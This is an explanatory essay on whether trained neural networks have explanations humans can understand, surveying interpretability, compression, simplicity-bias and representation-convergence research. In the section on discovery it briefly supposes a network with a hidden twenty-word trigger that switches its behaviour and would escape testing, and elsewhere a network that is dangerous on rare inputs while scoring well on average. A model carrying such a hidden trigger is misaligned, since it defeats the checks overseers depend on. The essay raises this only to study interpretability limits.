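# Explanatory optimism: do neural networks have explanations that humans can understand?

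## What does explanatory optimism claim?

Explanatory optimism is the view that humans could understand what a trained neural network does, given the right explanation. It is a premise of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal steps that cause it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) named the view and proposed it as a conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

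Researchers made this assumption before it was called explanatory optimism. In its history of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme from 2020 that already treated networks as interpretable parts joined by understandable algorithms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the same idea among the working assumptions that many researchers adopt informally, saying that any algorithm a network carries out has some description a human could follow.

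### A network and its parts

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. It computes the output in a series of layers. One common kind of layer computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the incoming list, W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers called weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and σ is a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Training automatically adjusts the weights, example by example, to improve the outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed. The numbers that the layers compute for an input are called its activations, and they change with every input.

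Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, discuss a network of this kind that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 images. In hospital use, it agreed with expert assessments about 90% of the time across four categories of density. The developers chose the architecture and the data, but training set the weights and so determined how the network tells dense tissue from fatty tissue, a method that nobody wrote down.

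To describe such a method, researchers need units larger than single numbers. A single neuron, which is one position in a layer's list of activations, often responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. So researchers look for features, which are properties that the network represents internally and uses. The network often represents a feature as a direction among its activations, meaning a fixed pattern spread over many neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests, from Jacqueline Harding, for whether activations represent a property. If the property is white tissue, the activations must first carry information about whether white tissue is present. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the classifications worse. Third, copying the relevant activations from an image with white tissue into the run for an image without any must make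 the network respond as if the second image contained white tissue.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the property in the world that the pattern stands for. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts with no natural human description, but they reserve "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret. On that usage, anyone who says that a network computes with features has already assumed part of explanatory optimism. On the neutral usage, a feature is any property that the network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

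A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable step or task. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Chris Olah and colleagues found features for windows, wheels and car bodies. The detectors for these features feed a detector for whole cars, and together they form a circuit.

Descriptions of a machine can also differ in level. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels in 1982. The computational level covers what the machine does and why that suits its purpose. The algorithmic level covers which representations it uses and which steps lead from input to output. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a machine that puts names in alphabetical order, "it sorts names" is a computational description. The algorithm might insert each name at its place in a growing list, or sort two halves and merge them, and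 the finished list is the same either way. The implementation might be a chip or a clerk with index cards.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that people already know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, which is multiplication by the weights on hardware that engineers designed. People mostly don't know the algorithm.

### Why the weights are not enough

Interpretability researchers know every weight in a network exactly. They can repeat any experiment with identical results, and they can change any activation and observe the effects. A physicist with similar access would know all the particles and forces and could move each atom at will. Even with this access, interpretability researchers typically cannot explain how a network does its job.

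One kind of explanation exists for every network and every input, and it shows why this is so. It is the whole calculation by which a network f turns an input x into an output y, with every multiplication and sum written down in order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this full trace the "straightforward explanation" and describe it as trivial. It amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. For a network with the architecture of the mammogram classifier, which has about eleven million weights, the trace for one image of standard size contains nearly two billion multiplications. Someone who read out one per second, day and night, would need more than fifty years to establish that this image received this label.

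A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), scores the trace against a list of qualities that philosophers of science look for in explanations. The trace does well on several of them because it is accurate and consistent, makes testable claims, and follows the causal chain without gaps. It also meets all four of the paper's conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation: it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, it refers to real parts, it goes step by step from cause to effect, and evidence could refute it. But it is not a good explanation, because it compresses nothing, treats each input separately and so never connects two cases, and predicts nothing new. Slightly changing a single weight also usually has no effect on performance, so the behaviour does not depend on the details of the trace.

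The claim that every network has an explanation is therefore true but trivial. To be interesting, explanatory optimism has to be a claim about explanations that help the people who read them.

### Understanding as compression

On one account, what the trace lacks is compression. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that a person understands a body of observations when they have something shorter from which they can reproduce the observations or predict further ones. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws. An astronomer who has the laws and a few measured values for each planet no longer needs the records.

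The idea has a precise form. Write L for description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. A model M compresses data D if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D),

where L(D | M) is the cost of writing down whatever the model fails to predict. Consider a string of 1,000 letters, each A or B, which costs 1,000 bits to store as it stands. Suppose the letters alternate, with ten exceptions. The rule might cost 100 bits. Each exception costs about ten more, because ten bits are enough to pick out one position in a thousand. The total is about 200 bits. If the letters came from coin tosses, there would almost certainly be no such saving, because there would be no pattern for a rule to capture.

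For a network, the data are the traces for all its possible inputs. The weights already summarize these traces compactly, since anyone who has the weights can regenerate any trace. An explanation has to improve on the weights, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs.

A short description doesn't necessarily explain anything, though. A zip file of the weights may be smaller than the weights and restores them exactly, but nobody learns anything by reading it. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point with a stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue into shorthand, which shortens the catalogue but adds nothing to astronomy. They argue that the same data contain more than one kind of structure. Shorthand and zip programs exploit regularities in the notation, such as recurring symbols, whereas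 Kepler exploited regularities in the motion of the planets. On their view, compression is a by-product of understanding, and one has to ask in each case what the compression captures.

Even a description that captures the right structure can be hard to use. In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that a single formula, written with one logical connective (↑, meaning "not both"), could serve as the only axiom for a system of logic that had previously needed several. This was a real discovery about logic, but it is nearly useless for everyday reasoning, where even the plain statement "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Queloz and Beckmann reply that the shorter M doesn't reduce the total length, because it makes L(D | M) longer, and for reasoning in practice that seems right. The example is still evidence against simply equating "short" with "intelligible". People prefer explanations that they can hold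 in memory, show to others and teach, and a count of bits measures those qualities only roughly.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation can be short and clear and still be wrong about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways it can be right. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if it also matches the intermediate steps the network takes to produce those outputs.

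Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. One adds them in turn, and the other computes 100 × 101 / 2. Both return 5,050. Someone who explains the first program by citing the formula will predict its output correctly but be wrong about how it works. This mistake becomes apparent when someone alters or breaks part of the program and tries to predict the result.

An explanation of a neural network is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's actual ones. This definition presupposes that there is something definite to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "ur-explanation", the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned, and they argue that it exists by adapting the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Williams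 and colleagues are more sceptical that there is a single correct account. In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, and the most useful way to divide up a system depends on what the investigator wants to know.

It is easy for an explanation to be faithful or short without being both. The full trace is perfectly faithful in both senses, but it is long. A remark such as "it looks for white tissue" is short, but may match very little of what happens inside the network. The optimist holds that trained networks have explanations that are both faithful and short, in a form that a person can follow.

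### The principle, strong and weak

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state explanatory optimism in terms of concepts. Let C_M be the set of concepts that the machine uses and C_H the set that humans have. Humans may be able to learn some of the machine concepts outside C_H, given effort or a good teacher. Alien concepts are those that the network uses and that no human could come to understand, even with help. The first version of the conjecture is that networks have few or no alien concepts that matter to their behaviour. This allows networks to use concepts that people do not yet understand but could learn.

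Explanatory optimism can also be stated as a claim about the reach of human intelligence. According to the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". According to the Weak Principle, they can understand most of what is important. A network has implicit explanatory knowledge when it has learned the regularities of its subject well enough to generalise, meaning to do well on inputs that were not in its training data.

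They acknowledge that they offer no argument that either principle is true, and they invite others to formalise both and then prove or refute them. They do argue that interpretability research depends on at least the weak one. An intelligible explanation might exist but be extremely hard to find, and in their view this would not count against the principle. They expect a successful argument to look like an existence proof in mathematics, which shows that something exists without producing it.

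### What the wording leaves open

"Explanatory complexity class" has no definition yet. The idea is modelled on computing, where one general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and the physicist David Deutsch has proposed that explanation is universal in a similar way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like a theory on which some intelligences can explain any other intelligence of the same class, but they leave it to future work. The principle is true by definition if the class contains exactly the systems that humans can understand, and very bold if it contains every possible network. Until the class is defined, a defender can always reply that an unintelligible network falls outside it. A defender could also reply that such a network lacks "implicit explanatory knowledge", because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty rules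 of thumb, and it is unclear whether the principle covers those cases.

What counts as "important" depends on purpose. Someone who wants to nudge a network's behaviour in one direction can ignore most of what it does, but someone who has to guarantee that it will never do a certain thing cannot. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede in general terms that people choose how precisely to interpret a network and how to measure that precision, and that both choices reflect what they value. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether anyone has explained what is important in it.

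The weak principle is also ambiguous, because "most important behaviour" could mean most of the behaviour that is important or only the behaviour that is most important. The surrounding discussion supports the first reading, since the authors suggest that one might measure "most" as variance explained, which is how much of the variation in some quantity an account reproduces. But suppose a network behaves normally on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and dangerously on the other. An explanation of the normal behaviour might score very well on any averaged measure, yet it would omit the dangerous behaviour that a safety engineer needs to know about.

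The claim also depends on who the human is and what help they have. Erasmus and colleagues observe that understanding varies with the person, so what is clear to the engineer who built a medical network may be opaque to the radiologist who uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume a human with sufficient time, good and concise explanations, memory devices and "cognitive tools". They set no limit on these, so the claim could become trivial again, because a reader with unlimited time and perfect records could work through the full trace and check every step. Their condition on length is meant to prevent this, but it restricts how fast an explanation may grow as networks get larger and doesn't specify how long is too long for a person.

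### Three claims in one

Much of the disagreement about explanatory optimism becomes easier to follow once one separates three claims that the phrase "networks are understandable" runs together:

- Structure: the network has structure that a compact description can capture.
- Grasp: a human could understand that description.
- Discovery: researchers can find it.

Each claim presupposes the ones above it and adds something that could fail.

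A network may lack the structure that a short explanation needs. Suppose someone assigns a random digit to each of 10,000 names and trains a network to return the digit for each name. If the training succeeds, the network has memorised a table. Any faithful account of its outputs must contain that table, which takes about 33,000 bits for the digits alone and has no pattern that would shorten it. Each entry is easy to understand. The short description "the network memorised a random table" is also true and useful, but it does not help anyone predict the digits.

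Structure can hold without grasp, since a network could have a compact, faithful description that humans cannot understand. A familiar illustration puts a rat in a maze where the food always lies down the prime-numbered turnings. The rule takes one line and is completely faithful to the maze, but the rat cannot learn it, presumably because it cannot form the concept of a prime number. A shorter rule or a longer lesson would not help. The worry is that humans might likewise be unable to form some of the concepts that a compact description of a network relies on. Grasp could also fail because of length, since a description that is compact compared with a trillion weights might still run to more pages than anyone could read.

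An explanation can be easy to understand but hard to find. Suppose a network behaves normally unless its input contains one particular sequence of twenty words, in which case it does something else. Anybody could understand that explanation, but researchers would be very unlikely to find it by trying inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ such sequences, far more than anyone could test. Inspecting the weights might reveal the trigger, but that depends on researchers' methods, not on whether the explanation is intelligible.

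Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of the principle covers structure and grasp but not discovery. Learning something from interpretability research requires all three. So evidence that current methods fail is not by itself evidence against the principle, and a proof of the principle would not by itself give researchers any explanations to use.

### Explainable in the ordinary sense

Five years before the principle was named, Erasmus and colleagues argued that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they become. They applied four standard accounts of scientific explanation to the mammogram classifier. A deductive explanation derives an event from laws and particular facts. For the classifier, one lists every weight and connection, adds the image's pixel values and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, and deduces the classification. A statistical explanation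 cites details of the training procedure and training images that make it probable that the network will be accurate. A causal explanation traces the signals from node to node. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and activities that lead from an initial state to a final one, at whatever level of detail the investigator finds appropriate.

The central thesis of explanatory optimism is that an explanation of any of these kinds is still an explanation, however complex it is. A deduction can have a million premises, or a mechanism many parts, and still explain. But complexity can prevent understanding, which depends partly on the person. Interpretation, on this view, therefore means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

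Some philosophers object that something is not an explanation if nobody gains understanding from it. Erasmus and colleagues answer that people can explain things they do not understand, as students often do on the way to understanding them. This dispute makes little difference to explanatory optimism. If the million-premise deduction counts as an explanation, then networks have explanations, and the interesting question is which of them people can understand. If it does not count, the same question becomes whether networks have explanations at all.

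Erasmus and colleagues' argument bears on only one of the three claims, the one about structure, and it supports a weaker version than the optimist needs. It shows that a network's outputs follow from its parts in an orderly way, but not that any description of the process is compact. The deductive explanation for a single mammogram lists every weight, which makes it very close to the full trace. The statistical explanation is much shorter, but it accounts for how often the network is right, not how it classifies an image. Erasmus and colleagues mention that there may be higher-level mechanistic explanations, which describe more intuitive activities of particular layers or nodes and would be easier for people to follow. Their argument doesn't establish whether such explanations exist for a given network, or how much of its behaviour they cover.

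## Why expect a trained network to have structure that can be explained?

A process can be orderly without having a short description, so the claim that networks contain compact structure needs separate arguments. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that a classical statistical model has whatever structure its builders give it, whereas a modern network starts out unorganised and acquires structure as it trains. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that regularities underlie the complexity of deep learning, but the regularities it describes are mostly coarse statistics of the training process. A law for how fast errors fall as the data grow can be correct without explaining how a particular network recognises dense tissue. There are six main reasons to expect structure inside individual networks as well.

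### Generalisation

The most direct argument starts from success on new inputs. It treats structure as compressibility, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, and has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must exploit some regularity that those inputs share with the training data.
2. Regularities are compressible.
3. So a network that generalises contains compressible structure.

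A 2017 experiment supports the first premise. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks still learned the random labels almost perfectly, but with no regularity connecting images to labels, they could only memorise them, and on new images they did no better than guessing. The same designs, trained in the same way on the true labels, generalised well.

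Showing that a network compresses its data doesn't show that the network itself can be explained. Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes and gets 95% of new images right. Recording a label takes about 3.3 bits without the network and about 0.45 bits with it, because only the network's mistakes need to be recorded. If the network has eleven million weights of 32 bits each, the bits saved exceed the 352 million needed to store the weights after about 120 million images. The network is then a compact description of the labels. But an explanation has to be a compact description of the network, and this calculation doesn't show that anyone could describe the weights in fewer bits.

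Generalisation is good evidence that a network has some regularity for an explanation to capture, but it doesn't show how much of the network that explanation would cover. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores every training image and gives each new image the label of the most similar stored one. It can generalise quite well, and its rule takes one sentence, but a faithful account of its outputs has to include all the stored images and their labels. A neural network might also combine a short rule with a long table, and a language model that can recite millions of separate facts presumably does so to some extent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say only that networks learn genuine algorithms in at least some cases.

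### The no-miracles argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true and that the things they describe exist. He said that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. For example, satellite navigation depends on predictions from relativity, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if those predictions came out right even though relativity was badly wrong.

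Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a neural network like a scientific theory. Both are compact, are derived from past data and predict new data, and networks are often extraordinarily good at prediction. That success would be a miracle if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. So the representations probably correspond to real things, at least roughly, and the computations to real regularities.

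They then use the argument a second time, with the network as the world and a researcher's explanation as the theory. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations pass Harding's tests for representation when researchers intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were still wrong about how the network works. This second argument matters because researchers have no independent copy of the ur-explanation to compare their own with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that the statistical tests researchers actually run may be much too weak to support the inference.

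The philosopher Colin Howson objected that the original argument ignores base rates. Suppose that 95% of true theories make successful predictions and 5% of false ones do. If 1% of candidate theories are true, 10,000 candidates will include 95 successful true theories and 495 successful false ones, so a successful theory has only a 16% chance of being true.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2016 that we should look at how often theories in the field succeed. If half of them do, and the other percentages stay the same, then half of the theories must be true, and a successful one is true 95% of the time. This reply helps with networks, since successful networks are common, but it helps less with researchers' explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one example that might qualify, an explanation of a small network that does modular addition, and they concede that some other explanations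 match their networks less well layer by layer. Trying many explanations and reporting the best one also raises the chance that a false one will pass.

The calculation also assumes that false theories rarely succeed, which is doubtful for networks. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that simple solutions to hard problems probably rely on superficial features. These features work on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fail elsewhere. Suppose one hospital treats more women with dense breasts than another, and its scanner leaves a faint mark on every image. A network could do well on new images from both hospitals by detecting the mark, without learning anything about breast tissue.

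A network can also succeed by combining many shallow regularities. A majority vote among 1,001 independent cues, each right 55% of the time, is right more than 99.9% of the time. A network that worked this way would generalise, and its cues would be real features of the world. Anyone could understand a single cue, but a faithful account would have to list them all, because no short theory would summarise them.

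The argument is therefore most convincing for networks that keep succeeding in conditions unlike their training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude from the argument that a network's ur-explanation is unique. Success alone can't establish uniqueness, since the two programs that add up the numbers from 1 to 100 are equally successful.

### Simplicity bias

A large network could fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, and most of them would do badly on new inputs, so something must favour those that do well. If this is a built-in bias toward simple functions, trained networks should tend to have simple behaviour whatever the task.

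Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). To keep the problem small enough to measure, they studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits by listing its outputs in order. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how short a standard compression method could make this string.

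They first set the weights of an untrained ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Each simple function came up far more often than each complex one, with a probability that fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

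A small change in the exponent would upset this balance. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 would, as a group, be 256 times as likely as the group of functions of complexity 20.

The researchers also weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks generalised much better than the weakly biased ones. The weaker bias wasn't enough for good generalisation, even though it made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. When the target function was very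 complex, both kinds of network did poorly.

Mingard and colleagues could roughly predict which functions training would find. After training on m examples, their estimate for the probability of a function f is proportional to

P(f)(1 − ε)^m,

where P(f) is the probability that the untrained network computes f, and ε is the fraction of all inputs on which f is wrong. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about one chance in 850 of fitting 64 random examples. So the data rule out most of the bad functions, and the bias settles which of the remaining ones the network is likely to learn. When the researchers grouped functions by complexity, this estimate captured the main trends in the trained networks. That suggests that, in this setting, the bias comes mainly from the network's architecture and starting weights and not from the training algorithm.

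They found a similar pattern in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Those networks were too large for the full calculation, so they had to use a different measure of complexity. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which arise during training.

These results are strong evidence that networks favour simple functions, but a simple function doesn't need a simple mechanism. A network might return zero for every input because thousands of large terms happen to cancel. "It always returns zero" would then describe the network's behaviour accurately but leave out the entire mechanism. In addition, the complexity measure is a compression algorithm, like a zip program, so the patterns it detects may not explain anything.

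Simplicity is also relative to the task, so the simplest function that predicts human writing well may still be extremely complicated. If a shortcut is simpler than the real solution, a bias toward simplicity favours the shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* bases a test on this, using a deliberately limited network to detect shortcuts in a dataset.

### Convergence

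Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained networks are coming to organise their inputs in more similar ways. If this organisation were just an accident of a network's starting weights, it should differ from one network to another. The paper's hypothesis is that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because images, text and other data all come from the same world. Few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so more capable networks should resemble one another more.

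Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score, called mutual nearest neighbours, is the proportion of items that appear on both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

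John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives one reason to expect a trained network to have structure that can be explained. Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away from it, so a few summary quantities carry nearly all the information that matters elsewhere, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. Wentworth conjectures that many kinds of learning systems, including humans, will use approximately the same summaries.

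How much convergence researchers find depends on how they measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look alike for purely statistical reasons. One reason is width, the number of activations in a layer. If two layers of widths d₁ and d₂ respond to n inputs in unrelated ways, the expected squared size of the covariance between them, in standard units, is d₁d₂/(n − 1), so several popular measures give higher scores to wider networks. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers provide 768 pairs, so the best score will look high even if every match is due to chance.

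To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the captions no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times to find what scores unrelated representations get by chance. They set a threshold τ that these chance scores exceed at most 5% of the time, and converted each real score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s was below τ. With a threshold of 0.25, for instance, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

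Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data, most of the trend disappeared. The correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one such measure and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another. When similarity was measured by mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, but distances did not match across models, even between close neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near which, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

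Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that both studies used only 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. In a larger collection, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the two models agree on less than 1% of close neighbours. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew.

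*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar result using a different approach. The more closely its test required models to agree on how similar two items are, the lower the corrected scores fell and the more the advantage of larger models faded. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) observes that studies with different criteria have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

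Only the agreement about broad categories remains. It is still hard to explain as an accident of starting weights, so it supports the claim that networks have structure. But it's unclear what the networks have in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what representations are converging to, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure doesn't establish that two networks represent the same thing. The similarity might come from human habits of description, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Networks with similar representations might also use them in quite different computations.

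### The no-coincidence principle

Another argument starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Eric Neyman applies this principle to neural networks in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a network with random weights. This is a surprising mathematical fact, so something in the trained network's internal structure should explain it.

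The principle is too vague to prove or refute, so Neyman proposes a precise version. It concerns logic circuits (arrangements of simple gates that operate on bits), not circuits inside a neural network. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits and is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

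If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random reversible function, each of these inputs would have about a one in a thousand chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. The probability of having none would be about e^(−2ⁿ), which here is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits still have this property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, because it turns all the final zeros into ones.

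Neyman conjectures that all such circuits have some reason that a computer could check. More precisely, there is a checking algorithm that receives a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time (so that its running time doesn't explode as the circuit grows), and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the surprising property, some advice string of polynomial length makes the algorithm accept.
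- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

The second condition prevents the algorithm from accepting everything. It also allows some mistakes, so the advice can be a plausible argument instead of a proof. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that every logical formula that can't be satisfied has a short proof of that fact.

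Not every coincidence needs an explanation. Jacob Hilton, who also works on the conjecture, explains that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by luck, and the principle covers only coincidences beyond that number. Experiments with small circuits give the conjecture some support. Neyman reports that when these circuits had the surprising property, the structure responsible was very obvious. This is only weak evidence about large circuits.

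The reason in this conjecture only has to be one that an algorithm can check. Neyman notes that the advice might not naturally read as a description of the circuit's structure. The Alignment Research Center wants to feed explanations into automated tasks, such as estimating the risk of rare failures. It isn't looking for explanations that humans can understand, because it doesn't think it's safe to assume that the structures relevant to safety will be understandable. In 2025, it adopted the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025), which doesn't require a human reader either.

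The conjecture also doesn't promise that the advice will be short. It allows the advice's length to be polynomial in the circuit's size, so the advice for a circuit with a million gates could run to a trillion symbols. Neyman thinks that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size is probably enough, but even that would not be shorter than the circuit. Memorising networks also have the property that the argument starts from. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels made almost no errors on their training data because they had stored the answers.

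### Brains

Brains are a more concrete analogy. They did not evolve to be easy to study, and early researchers had only crude tools. Yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that an electric current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward and changed the rat's behaviour. Robert Heath reported similar effects in humans in 1963, and later researchers temporarily switched off learned fear responses in mice. If a learning system that nobody designed to be understood has parts with recognisable functions, trained networks may have them too. Researchers also have much better access to networks than to brains.

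The analogy between brains and trained networks may fail because brains have to survive injuries and parasites. This favours redundancy, which may be why an electrode placed roughly in the right area can have a clear effect. Networks don't face those dangers, so training might instead produce something like the shortest possible program for a task, in which every part does several jobs and any change disrupts everything else. We could not explain such a program by compressing it, because by definition it has no shorter description.

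Real networks don't seem to be that efficient, since slightly changing one weight usually makes no difference. Some training methods also deliberately disrupt networks, for example by switching off random activations. And every part has to keep working with the others while training changes all of them, which may favour parts with stable roles.

So the objection weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it. The larger problem is that the brain experiments don't provide enough for an explanation. They show that stimulating a region has a certain effect, but not how the brain computes rewards, and the word "reward" may only approximately describe what the region does.

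### Structure without a human reader

All six arguments give some reason to expect structure, but none has a premise about what humans can understand. A regularity can exist without anyone being able to follow it, just as the rat can't follow the rule about prime-numbered turnings. Neither measuring complexity in bits nor checking advice with an algorithm involves a reader. People have found meaningful parts in brains by their effects, which they could have done without understanding what the parts compute. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that two separately trained networks could converge on the same internal distinction even if humans had no adequate concept for it.

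Convergence would best support the claim that humans can understand networks if humans converged on the same representations too. Wentworth hypothesizes that they do, and Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks' representations partly match brain activity. But the evidence for convergence between networks mostly concerns broad categories, such as cars or animals, for which people already have words. Concepts that humans lack would more likely involve finer detail, where a vision model's representations already differ from a language model's.

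## Could the shortest faithful explanation be too long for a person?

A network's structure can be real and still be too big for anyone to take in. If a network has learned a hundred million separate regularities, a complete description has to include them all. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that training on a complicated world leads to something like this. They were writing mainly for neuroscientists, to warn them that brains may pose the same problem.

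### Short code, long weights

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code in a course. Training then produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how the trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog. By their demanding standard, someone with a good language for describing trained networks could use it to write a strong image recogniser or Go player without training a network.

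The code is short because it specifies only how to build and train the network, and most of the information in a trained network comes from the world. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts can't be deduced from one another, so each has to be stored separately. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that performs as well as a person presumably has to store a comparable amount.

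They use two games to show the difference this makes. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows how many rules perfect play at Go would take. The rules of Go strategy are heavy-tailed, which means that any small set of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Suppose there were a million such rules, with the tenth worth a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on. The first ten rules would provide 20% of the total value and the first thousand would provide 52%, but reaching 90% would take about 237,000.

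Lillicrap and Kording also make a weaker argument, based on counting. They put the number of reasonably probable Go games at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ and point out that knowledge that rules out half of them is almost useless. But a good rule applies at many moves, and one that halved the options at each of 800 moves would divide the number of games by about 10²⁴¹. A game can also have a simple strategy however many positions it has. In Nim, where players take counters from piles, a one-line rule gives perfect play for any number of counters.

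Their evidence from real networks is now dated. In 2019, researchers could not easily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Reading that many aloud at one per second would take 28 hours. Yet Lillicrap and Kording stress that the shrunken networks were not understandable either, so length can't have been the only obstacle.

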